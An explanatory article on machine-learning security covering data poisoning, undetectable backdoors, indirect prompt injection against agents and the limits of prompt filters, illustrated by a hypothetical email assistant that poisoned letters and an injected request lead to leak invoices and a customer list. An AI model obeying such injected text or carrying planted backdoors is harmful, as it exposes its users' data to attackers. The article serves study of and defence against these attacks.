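# How AI systems fail in ways conventional IT security does not cover: training data, language inputs and automated actions

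## How conventional software is secured, and where machine learning departs from it

Machine-learning security is the part of computer security that deals with programs whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers began studying it in the early 2000s, starting with spam filters and software that detects intruders in network traffic. Much of the work today concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Companies build assistants on these models, and some of these assistants can search a mailbox, run commands on a computer or move money.

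Conventional security assumes that a program's code determines what it does, that the program can keep the data it processes separate from the commands it carries out, and that its output can have only the effects a programmer provided for. Real software often falls short of these assumptions, but engineers usually know what a fix would look like. Language models weaken all three assumptions, and some of the resulting failures have no equally good fix yet.

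### The bug that someone can fix

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sorts security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. These violations damage what are now called confidentiality, integrity and availability. Reading another person's mail breaches confidentiality, altering it breaches integrity, and locking the owner out of the mailbox breaches availability.

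The traditional security objectives of confidentiality, integrity and availability also apply to language models if their definitions are broadened somewhat. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) include the correctness of a model's behaviour under integrity, and attacks that run up the victim's computing bill under availability. They also add other objectives, including "agency control", the requirement that a model not do more than its user intended.

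A typical failure in conventional software is a bug, a mistake in the code. An engineer can find the mistake, correct it, test the correction and send it to every customer as a patch. One example is a bug that allows SQL injection, an attack named after the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a web shop looks up customers by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a ready-made query, between quotation marks that show where the name begins and ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early, and the database will treat the rest of the typed text as part of the command. That text could make the database return every customer's record or delete the whole table.

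Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the name, and the program sends the name to the database separately, as a value. The name can then contain any characters without changing the structure of the query. SQL injection persists where programmers still build queries by joining strings. In March 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted that manufacturers were still making products with the flaw despite two decades of documented remedies. But anyone who reads the code for a given query can tell whether it is parameterised.

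### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Some bugs always remain, so engineers also limit the harm a program can do when it goes wrong. Least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, means giving a component only the access its task needs. On Android, for example, a developer selects from a set of permissions for an app that does a fixed set of jobs, and a reviewer can read the app's code to check whether the jobs require those permissions (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*).

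A program with legitimate access to a file can also use that access on behalf of someone who has no right to it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) kept statistics on its own use. To let it save them, staff gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

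Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong only when the staff added the licence. A list of forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and some users might have had legitimate reasons to use that directory. He concludes that the compiler drew authority from both the company and the user but had no way to mark which authority applied to which file. He favours using capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in their glossary as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder's right to an object. The user would hand over a ticket for the output file along with the request, so a user with no ticket for the billing file could not get the compiler to write there.

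*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the same condition for assistants that run on language models. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. An assistant is a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user who lacks permission, (user, resource) ∉ *R*, because the assistant itself has permission, (assistant, resource) ∈ *R*. In the paper's example, an employee asks for a list of everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, and it answers the request.

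### From training text to a tool call

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training determines their values. Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its prediction for each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent by training it further on material such as sample conversations and people's ratings of answers. A company can also train the model further on its own documents, which is called fine-tuning.

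Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the general form of learning from labelled examples:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Training searches the functions $f$ that the system could compute for the one with the smallest total error $\ell$ over the training pairs. In pretraining, $x_i$ is a stretch of text and $y_i$ is the next token. Every training example contributes a term to the sum, so whoever supplies an example has some influence on the resulting model, though usually very little. No line of code in the finished model corresponds to a particular behavior. An engineer who wants to remove a behavior can retrain the model and measure whether the behavior has diminished, but this gives weaker assurance than seeing the placeholder in a query.

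When someone uses the finished model, ordinary software around it assembles its input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software puts together a list containing a system prompt with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the user's folders and permissions, and finally the user's request. Each item has a role, and roles rank in priority from system, the highest, through developer and user to assistant. A server turns the list into one text, then converts that text into a single sequence of integers, called tokens. Documents that the software retrieves along the way go into the same sequence.

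That single sequence, containing text from every source, is the model's context window. (Engineers also use the term for the sequence's maximum length, as Bolin does.) Labels in the context window mark where each item came from. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the label on a tool's output is supposed to mean that the model should consider the content but never obey it. But the label is also made of tokens in that sequence, and its effect depends on what the model learned about labels in training. A language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query, which lets a database handle the command and the name separately. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) observes that every token of a model's input can contribute to its output.

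An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, which names an operation and its parameters in an agreed format. Software recognises the format and carries out the operation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives sending an email and transferring funds as examples. In Codex, the software then adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. Bolin mentions that one request could set off hundreds of calls. No programmer fixes their order in advance. The order depends on how the model processes its context, which, as *Bounded Agents* stresses, includes untrusted material.

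### An office email assistant

A hypothetical trading firm gives its staff an email assistant. The firm licensed a general-purpose language model and fine-tuned it on five years of company messages so that the replies would sound like the firm's. The assistant reads incoming mail, drafts answers and sends the routine ones itself.

Anyone can add to the firm's archive by writing to the firm. An attacker could send harmless-looking letters over several months, and the letters and the staff's replies could then go into the next round of fine-tuning. If they repeat a pattern, such as a certain kind of enquiry that always gets a full price list in return, the assistant may learn the pattern as house style. This is data poisoning, the placing of chosen examples in a model's training data to change how it behaves. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains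 a particular trigger, so an assistant with a backdoor can answer every test message properly if none of them contains the trigger. How many letters an attacker would need is a matter for experiment. The attack doesn't alter the firm's software, so a code review would find nothing wrong.

A letter can also affect a model that was never trained on it. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The attacker can type the text into the assistant, which is direct prompt injection, or place it in material the model reads during its work, such as an email or a web page, which is indirect prompt injection. Jailbreaking, a related term, usually means getting a model to break its safety rules, which may or may not be the aim of an injection. The firm's assistant is exposed to indirect injection because it is designed to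 read incoming mail. A letter about a late delivery could include a sentence telling the assistant to forward the latest invoices to the sender. The mail server treats that sentence as ordinary content, but in the model's context window it appears alongside the employee's real request, in the same language.

The firm cannot forbid the assistant to act on what letters say, because doing so is much of what makes it useful. If a customer asks for the contract to go to a colleague instead, a helpful assistant sends it there. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with programs that load extra code while they run. Web browsers do this constantly, and they limit the risk by checking where the code came from and restricting what it can do. Christodorescu and colleagues say current agents lack a dependable version of either safeguard.

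Unlike a chatbot, which only displays text on a screen, the email assistant sends real messages, so its errors can reach other people's inboxes. The assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because the letter's author has no access to the invoices but can benefit from the assistant's access. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) points to a version with several agents, in which one with few permissions summarises hostile text and passes the summary to another with many.

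Least privilege would limit the damage, but it is harder to apply here than on a phone. If an employee asks the assistant to tell Anna that the order has shipped, the assistant needs permission to send one message to one person. If the next request is for a summary of last week's complaints, it needs read access and no permission to send. Christodorescu and colleagues use a similar pair of requests, about comments on a software project, to show that the right permissions become known only once the user has stated the task. It is easier to grant every permission at the start, and *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* describes that as the default among agents in 2025, with every tool available at any time.

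An attack can combine these weaknesses. Suppose the planted letters have taught the assistant that enquiries in a certain style come from the firm's auditors and get documents without question. Months later, a letter in that style arrives with a sentence asking for the customer list. That sentence alone might have failed, since developers train models to ignore many such requests, but the learned habit leads the model to comply. The model produces a tool call, the mail software checks that the assistant may send mail, and the list goes out, having passed every conventional check. The reply then joins the archive, where the next round of fine-tuning will use it as an example of good service. This firm is invented, but Natanzi and Tang note that many real attacks are compositional, and they sketch one in which hidden instructions in a poisoned document lead to the use of a tool with too much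 access.

### Where the concern came from, and what did not change

The problem appeared early in spam filtering. Starting in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes of wording could get a message past a simple learned filter while leaving it readable. Inputs altered just enough to make a model err later became known as adversarial examples. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks that alter training, which they called "causative", from attacks that only probe a finished system for blind spots. Causative attacks were the forerunner of what is now called data poisoning. The paper also noted that an attacker could "mis-train" a detector to reject so much legitimate traffic that administrators might switch it off. Two years later, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*,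 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did something close to this to SpamBayes, a real email filter, and made it useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, would drop a translation task and follow an instruction in the sentence it was meant to translate. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term and compared the flaw to SQL injection, because developers were building prompts by joining strings, as careless programmers build queries. A Twitter user had coined the same phrase in May, the month Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI. Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, with instructions and data in separate inputs. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*,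 he wrote that he had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably, though he knew how to beat SQL injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that the parameterised version looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a related argument in December 2025.

AI systems also have every conventional weakness. An attacker who has the password to the trading firm's mail account, or who finds that the firm has not patched its server, does not need to know anything about machine learning. Natanzi and Tang's catalogue includes exposed network endpoints, vulnerable software libraries and insecure updates alongside the newer entries. Gaps also open where one supplier's protection stops and another's should begin. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only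 the built-in tool for running commands, so tools from other sources have to enforce their own limits. A breach that involves a language model is therefore not necessarily an AI failure, since the cause may have been a stolen password.

### Kinds of evidence

Claims about these failures rest on very different kinds of evidence. A theorem covers all the cases that meet its assumptions, and only those. Barreno and colleagues proved the minimum number of data points that an attacker must supply to shift a simple anomaly detector towards a chosen target. Their proof assumes that the detector is a sphere of fixed radius and that the attacker knows everything about it. The result explains why an attacker benefits from patience, but it gives no such minimum for a language model.

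Controlled experiments can show cause because the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest constant. Most report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two measures can differ widely, since an attacker with fifty tries per case may fail on nearly every attempt and still succeed in most cases. A high rate shows that the attack works on that model in that set-up, but a low rate is harder to interpret because it covers only the attacks that someone tried. Barreno and colleagues warned that testing a learning system against one type of attack would start an arms race with attackers who devise others. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models had near-perfect benchmark scores, yet human testers and adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to the particular defence, succeeded close to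 100% of the time.

Demonstrated attacks on real products test the whole system, including its permissions and filters. Christodorescu and colleagues collect eleven, against products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. A demonstration shows that an attack was possible at the time, but not how often criminals use it, and the vendor may have fixed the flaw since. Attacks found in the wild show that someone was motivated enough to try them, but investigators see only the attacks that were noticed, and often cannot tell whether they worked.

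Incident reports are the most uneven of these sources. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), in the AI Incident Database, is filed under an entry on a Twitter bot that strangers hijacked with prompt injection. The report reproduces Willison's blog post, so counting both would count the same observation twice. Such reports establish that an event happened, and sometimes how, but the number of reports depends as much on the attention events receive as on how often they occur.

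Expert judgement is useful where nobody has measured anything, and most useful when the expert gives reasons others can check. Willison's change of mind between September 2022 and April 2023 is evidence of how the problem looked to someone trying to solve it, but it does not prove that a solution is impossible.

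## Theory: why data can steer a model and text can command it

Emails can make the trading firm's email assistant go wrong by entering its training data or its context window. Researchers have tried to prove results about both routes. A reader can follow most of the proofs with a little calculus and probability, and all the results depend a good deal on their assumptions.

### How far a little bad data moves a model

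Suppose a share ε of the training data comes from an attacker and the rest is clean. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, write the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, as a weighted average:

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all of the model's parameters together, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average error on clean examples, and $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the average error on the attacker's. With no poison, training would settle at the parameters θ₀ that make the clean loss smallest. With a small share of poison the minimum moves, to a first approximation, by

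$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g$$

The symbol *g* is the slope of the poison loss at θ₀ minus the slope of the clean loss there. The clean slope is zero because θ₀ is the bottom of the clean loss, so *g* equals the poison slope. The minus sign in the formula means that the parameters move downhill on the attacker's loss. *H* is the curvature of the clean loss (the matrix of its second derivatives), which measures how sharply the clean error rises when the parameters leave θ₀. The formula uses the inverse of *H* because the parameters move far in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat and very little where it is steep.

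Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, with a clean loss of ½θ², which has its minimum at 0, and a poison loss of ½(θ − 10)², which has its minimum at 10. At θ = 0 the curvature is 1 and *g* is −10. If one example in a thousand is poisoned, ε is 0.001 and the shift is −0.001 × (−10) = 0.01. The clean loss rises from 0 to ½ × 0.01² = 0.00005. The attacker wanted to move θ to 10 but moved it only to 0.01, with almost no visible loss of quality in the model. Doubling the amount of poison would double the shift and quadruple the rise in clean loss.

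The attacker does much better where the clean loss is flat. If the clean loss were a hundred times flatter, at 0.005θ², the same amount of poison would give a shift of about 1 by the formula. (The exact minimum is at 0.91, since the formula drops terms in ε² and higher.)

### The damage Halder and colleagues measured

Halder and colleagues also pretrained real language models, with between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters, on text containing different shares of poison. The poison was short conversations in which a trigger was followed by either random characters or a passage of French. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same architecture, amount of text and training schedule, and compared the two on clean text.

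Their yardstick was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

In the one-parameter example, *a* is 2 because doubling the poison quadruples the damage. The exponents in the real models were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and during training.

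A more complicated smooth model would not explain a generic exponent of, say, 1.3, which needs some ingredient that is not smooth. If the loss depends smoothly enough on ε (mathematicians say analytically), the damage is a sum of whole-number powers of ε. At the bottom of the clean loss the slope is zero, which removes the ε term and leaves ε² as the largest. If the model starts slightly away from the bottom, the ε term returns, but its exponent, 1, is also a whole number.

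The ingredient Halder and colleagues propose is a combination of heavy-tailed data, in which rare and extreme examples carry much of the information, with a cut-off that depends on the amount of poison. Imagine a learner that clips every value above a level τ. Clipping throws away some of what the rare clean examples could teach, and this error shrinks as τ⁻ᵝ when the cut-off rises. But a higher cut-off also gives poisoned examples more pull, in proportion to ετᵞ. The level that balances the two errors depends on ε, and at that level the damage grows as

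$$\varepsilon^{\,2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the exponent is 4/3. Under the smooth formula, cutting the poison from 1% of the data to 0.1% would reduce the damage a hundredfold. With an exponent of 4/3, the reduction is only about 22-fold, so small amounts of poison matter more than the smooth formula predicts.

They then solve a simplified regression problem, in which each example informs just one parameter, and find that the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. For the same tail, the damage grows as ε to the power 4/3 when every parameter has plenty of examples and as ε to the power 3/5 when each has only a few. With only a few examples, a single poisoned one can dominate the parameter it affects, whereas plenty of clean examples would dilute it.

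The argument is more tentative for language models than for this regression. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time acts as a cut-off, because models learn slowly in the flat directions of the loss, and that these flat directions have a heavy tail. Their evidence for the tail comes from one model with 168 million parameters, and they say the modelling assumptions behind the link still need to be established. They also measured only general quality on clean text, which an attacker planting a backdoor would want to leave unchanged.

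### Why a backdoor can depend on a count

The shift formula works only if the clean loss curves upwards in every direction. A trigger that never occurs in clean data breaks this condition. A parameter that responds only to the trigger has no effect on clean examples, so the clean loss is flat in that parameter's direction and *H* has no inverse.

A toy model shows what happens instead. It is an illustration made up for this purpose and describes no real system. One weight, *w*, measures how strongly the trigger brings out the planted behaviour. It starts at 0, and the attacker wants it at 1. Training handles one example at a time, and each poisoned example moves *w* by a fixed fraction η, the learning rate, of the distance that remains. A clean example doesn't contain the trigger, so it leaves *w* where it is. After *k* poisoned steps,

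$$w_k = 1-(1-\eta)^k$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, *w* has covered 63% of the distance after 100 poisoned steps and 92% after 250. The formula does not include the amount of clean data, so *w* ends at 0.92 whether the 250 poisoned examples are 2.5% of a training set of 10,000 or 0.0025% of one of 10 million. The clean data does not pull *w* back, whereas in the earlier example every clean step pulled θ back towards 0, so the share of poison determined the outcome.

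The clean loss doesn't rise in the toy model, because *w* has no effect on clean text. Anyone who monitored the finished model's perplexity on ordinary documents would see no change.

In real models, unlike the toy model, parameters serve many purposes at once, and clean text usually contains parts of a trigger even if it never contains the whole, so some clean training does counteract the poisoning. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would gradually reduce *w* over a long run of clean examples. The toy model shows only that an attacker could need a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the training data. Experiments have to establish how closely real models match this, and the next section covers the best-known one, which used 250 poisoned documents. For the trading firm, the toy model gives a reason to think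 that a large archive may be no protection, because an attacker may not have to write more letters as the archive grows.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The firm may be unable to find a backdoor by examining the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some models can contain backdoors that such an examination would not find, if certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold. The attacker in that paper is much better placed than someone who writes letters, because the attacker trains the model.

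"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The bank tests the classifier on applications held back from training, finds it as accurate as promised, and starts using it. Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

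In the simpler construction, the bank can query the classifier but cannot look inside. The company adds a component that treats part of every application as a digital signature on the rest and sets the answer whenever the signature is valid. Valid signatures practically never arise by chance, and nobody can forge one without the key, so the bank could test for years without finding an application on which the tampered and original classifiers disagree. Seeing other people's doctored applications succeed would not help the bank make one either. The method works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who could read the classifier's internals might well notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

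They also built backdoors that stay hidden from a bank with full access to the model, including its weights and training data. They did this for only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. In one of them, which uses a method called random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the output layer. The company uses the bank's data and follows the bank's algorithm exactly, but it draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would be as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, a problem that underlies much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The other network uses a common kind of artificial neuron called a ReLU, and its backdoor relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint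 pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data. The company activates the lattice backdoor by adding the key to the input, so anyone who has a single doctored application and the original can work out the key.

Neither network resembles a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the fully hidden backdoors would survive the training that developers normally do after setting a network's first random values. They do show that a supplier can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves it unchanged. They also doubt that an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well by poisoning data, since known statistical tests detect the traces that poisoning leaves.

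Four years later Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, followed up that doubt with a theorem on a related question, whether a defender can learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Suppose the attacker's rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the backdoor works on new triggers, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

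Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The easy rule asked whether the number at one secret position in a list of sixteen was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The hard rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret multipliers. On this rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, even though the attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples.

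However, the defender needs labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko assumes that the defender has them and notes that access to the weights does not by itself supply them. An existing search tool produced good enough examples when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but most runs failed when the trigger required ten strings together. A firm that has never seen the trigger and has no idea what it might look like may have no examples to use.

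The two results mean that if a correspondent plants a backdoor through letters, the trading firm could in principle reconstruct it after an incident. But a supplier who delivers finished weights can hide things in ways a letter-writer cannot, so the firm would have to trust the supplier or check how the model was trained, including where the random numbers used in training came from.

### One space for instructions and data

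An attacker can carry out prompt injection without access to the model's training. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), three independent researchers, argue in their preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no defence inside an ordinary language model can prevent prompt injection perfectly, in the way that a parameterised query prevents SQL injection.

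Pant and colleagues first define what a perfect defence would achieve, a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control. It applies to those model outputs that are control decisions, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. These decisions may depend on what untrusted text means, since an assistant should refuse a harmful request and grant a harmless one, but not on how the text expresses that meaning. A model violates the property if, for example, it makes one decision about a letter as written and a different one after someone appends a string of meaningless characters.

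A model first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, so the word "send" gets the same embedding in the developer's system prompt as in a stranger's letter. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on which of three models' tokenizers they used.

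Next they ask how well anyone could tell the source of a piece of text from the model's internal numbers. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and let *p*(*z*) and *q*(*z*) be the probabilities that each produces the internal state *z*. The best possible guesser always names the source that makes *z* more likely, and is wrong whenever the other one produced it. That happens with probability ½ Σ min(*p*, *q*). The total variation distance, TV, is 1 − Σ min(*p*, *q*), which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The smallest possible error is therefore

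$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

If TV is 0.98, the distributions barely overlap, but even the best possible guesser gets the source wrong ½ × 0.02, or 1%, of the time. The error is zero only when the distributions don't overlap at all.

The argument then turns to attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in its context window. To compute a new state at position *c*, the model adds up contributions from the positions it can draw on, and this sum splits by source:

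$$\tilde h_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W h_j$$

*T* is the set of trusted positions and *U* the set of untrusted ones. The state at position *j* is $h_j$, *W* is a matrix of learned numbers, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight that position *j* receives. To answer a letter, the email assistant must give the letter some weight at the positions that produce the answer. Those positions also produce the tool call, so numbers derived from the letter enter the calculation that determines whether to send an email and to whom.

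Finally, a request can be reworded, translated or respelled in endless ways without changing its meaning, and developers can train a model on only finitely many of these variants. Correct decisions on those do not guarantee correct decisions on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside this shared computation can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

### How much the proof establishes

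The raw embeddings of trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap, but a model does not compute its output directly from them. By the time it produces a tool call, the state at each position also reflects the token's position and the surrounding text, which could in principle completely reveal the token's source. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the states still overlap at that stage.

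They support the assumption with a measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They compared the model's averaged internal states for 300 texts from system prompts and 300 from user messages at five layers, using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is larger when two sets of data differ more. It was 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31, which they interpret as partial separation that weakens towards the output. But the statistic is not the total variation distance, and its value does not show whether two distributions overlap. The two collections also differ in subject and style, so some of the measured difference may be unrelated to trust. Ye and colleagues' measurements of role confusion, covered in a later section, test more directly how models represent the source of a text.

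A 1% error is an average over text as it ordinarily occurs, not an attacker's success rate. If one message in a hundred could pass for the developer's own words, an attacker can look for such messages and send only those, which might push the success rate far above 1%. A model can also follow a sentence it has correctly classified as a stranger's. But the success rate could also be far below 1%, because a model may misclassify a sentence as the developer's and still not act on it. Pant and colleagues give a version of the formula in which the attacker chooses text to make TV as small as possible, but they attach no numbers to it.

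The proof also has a gap near the end. The final step goes from the premise that finite training cannot certify the untested variants to the conclusion that the model must fail on one of them, which doesn't follow. A model that refused every tool call, whatever it had read, would satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control, and it could have the embeddings and attention described in the proof. It would be useless, but it is a counterexample to the strong reading of the theorem, on which every such model has a flaw. The weaker reading still holds, that training on examples cannot by itself guarantee how a model will behave on inputs nobody tried. This applies to learned behaviour in general, not only to prompt injection.

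Their own attack test also gives little support to the strong reading. They tried five known injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every time. The wording and length of the refusals changed, which shows that the injected text affected the output, but not the decision to refuse. They cite better evidence from 2023, when Zou and colleagues found strings of apparently meaningless characters that made several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. In those models, at least, control decisions depended on something other than meaning.

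### The comparison with buffer overflows

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, an old and damaging flaw in conventional software. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory. An overflow happens when a program copies input into a space too small for it, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. If the overwritten memory includes the address where the processor will continue, an attacker can redirect the processor to machine code hidden in the input, and the computer runs the attacker's data as a program.

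A US Air Force study pointed to the risk in 1972, and workable defences took about three decades to accumulate. From 1998 compilers could place a known value, called a canary, beside the return address so that the program could detect an overwrite. Operating systems began to arrange memory at random, which made addresses hard to guess. In 2003 the chip maker AMD introduced the no-execute bit, which lets the operating system mark a region of memory as data that the processor must not run. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of code already in memory. Languages such as Rust and Java go further by preventing most overflows.

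In this comparison, the context window corresponds to the shared memory, and a filter that looks for suspicious prompts corresponds to the canary. The no-execute bit would correspond to a model that separates instructions from data by construction. Pant and colleagues say the analogy is not part of their proof. It explains why one might expect a series of partial defences, and why they recommend limiting the damage a model can do after a prompt injection.

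The analogy is weakest at the no-execute bit, which lets a processor refuse to run data. That works because ordinary programs hardly ever need to run data. The email assistant often has to act on requests in a letter, so even if the firm marked every letter as data, it would still have to decide which requests the assistant should carry out. The three decades are also a poor guide to how long this problem will take to fix, because an overflow begins with a missing check on the length of the input, and engineers always knew what fixing that would involve.

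### The defence trilemma

A company that uses someone else's model usually cannot change how it works, so it may put a filter in front of the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a wrapper, a function *D* that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Each prompt *x* gets a score *f*(*x*) for how far the model's response departs from acceptable behaviour, and the prompt counts as safe if its score is below a threshold τ.

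Ideally, the wrapper would be continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. It would also leave safe prompts unchanged and make every unsafe prompt safe. By the theorem, no wrapper can do all three if both safe and unsafe prompts exist and the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it cannot be split into two separate parts.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each number be its own score, and let a prompt be safe if its score is below a threshold of 0.5. The wrapper has to leave every safe prompt unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold. The general proof uses the same argument. The set of prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged includes its own edge, while the set of safe prompts does not, so the wrapper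 must let through some prompt on the edge of the safe set.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so the deduction is unlikely to contain an error. Lean cannot verify whether the assumptions describe a real filter.

A failure exactly at the threshold may also be harmless. If the model's response at that score is a polite refusal, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, the theorem is true and nobody is hurt. For clearly unsafe prompts to survive, the score has to rise steeply enough near the edge. Their condition is

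$$G > \ell\,(K+1)$$

*G* is the slope of the score at the edge, *K* limits how much the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the most the score changes per unit of distance the wrapper moves a prompt.

The theorem was tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, using a two-dimensional map of prompts with 82 filled cells, 66 of them unsafe. A smooth wrapper designed to meet the condition was predicted to leave three particular cells unsafe, and it left those three and 65 others unsafe. This wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have made them safer, so the result confirms the theorem for a wrapper that nobody would use in practice. Other wrappers moved prompts in jumps. With jumps of at most one cell, 55 cells remained unsafe. With jumps of up to five cells, 3 remained unsafe, and with jumps of up to eight, none did.

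The theorem therefore depends mainly on continuity and on the requirement that safe prompts stay exactly as they are. On the line from 0 to 1, a wrapper could multiply every number up to 0.5 by 0.98 and send everything above that to 0.49. This wrapper is continuous, no result exceeds 0.49, and no safe prompt moves by more than 0.01. Bhatt and colleagues have a version of the theorem for wrappers that preserve scores only approximately, but here it implies only that some prompt ends up with a score of at least 0.49, which is still safe.

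A system that may refuse input escapes the theorem more simply. If prompts are points on a line, such a system could pass everything below 0.5 and replace everything else with 0, a stock harmless prompt. Bhatt and colleagues use this example to show that their theorem needs continuity. Refusal breaks continuity because one of two nearly identical prompts can go through while the other does not. In their introduction, they list classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure they study, but they later exempt discrete classifiers and systems that may reject input, which include many practical filters.

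Real prompts are strings of tokens, with no smooth path from one word to the next. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues instead prove that a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every attack with the same stock text is designed to do this. A company should therefore log prompts before they are filtered, because afterwards an attack may look just like an innocent message.

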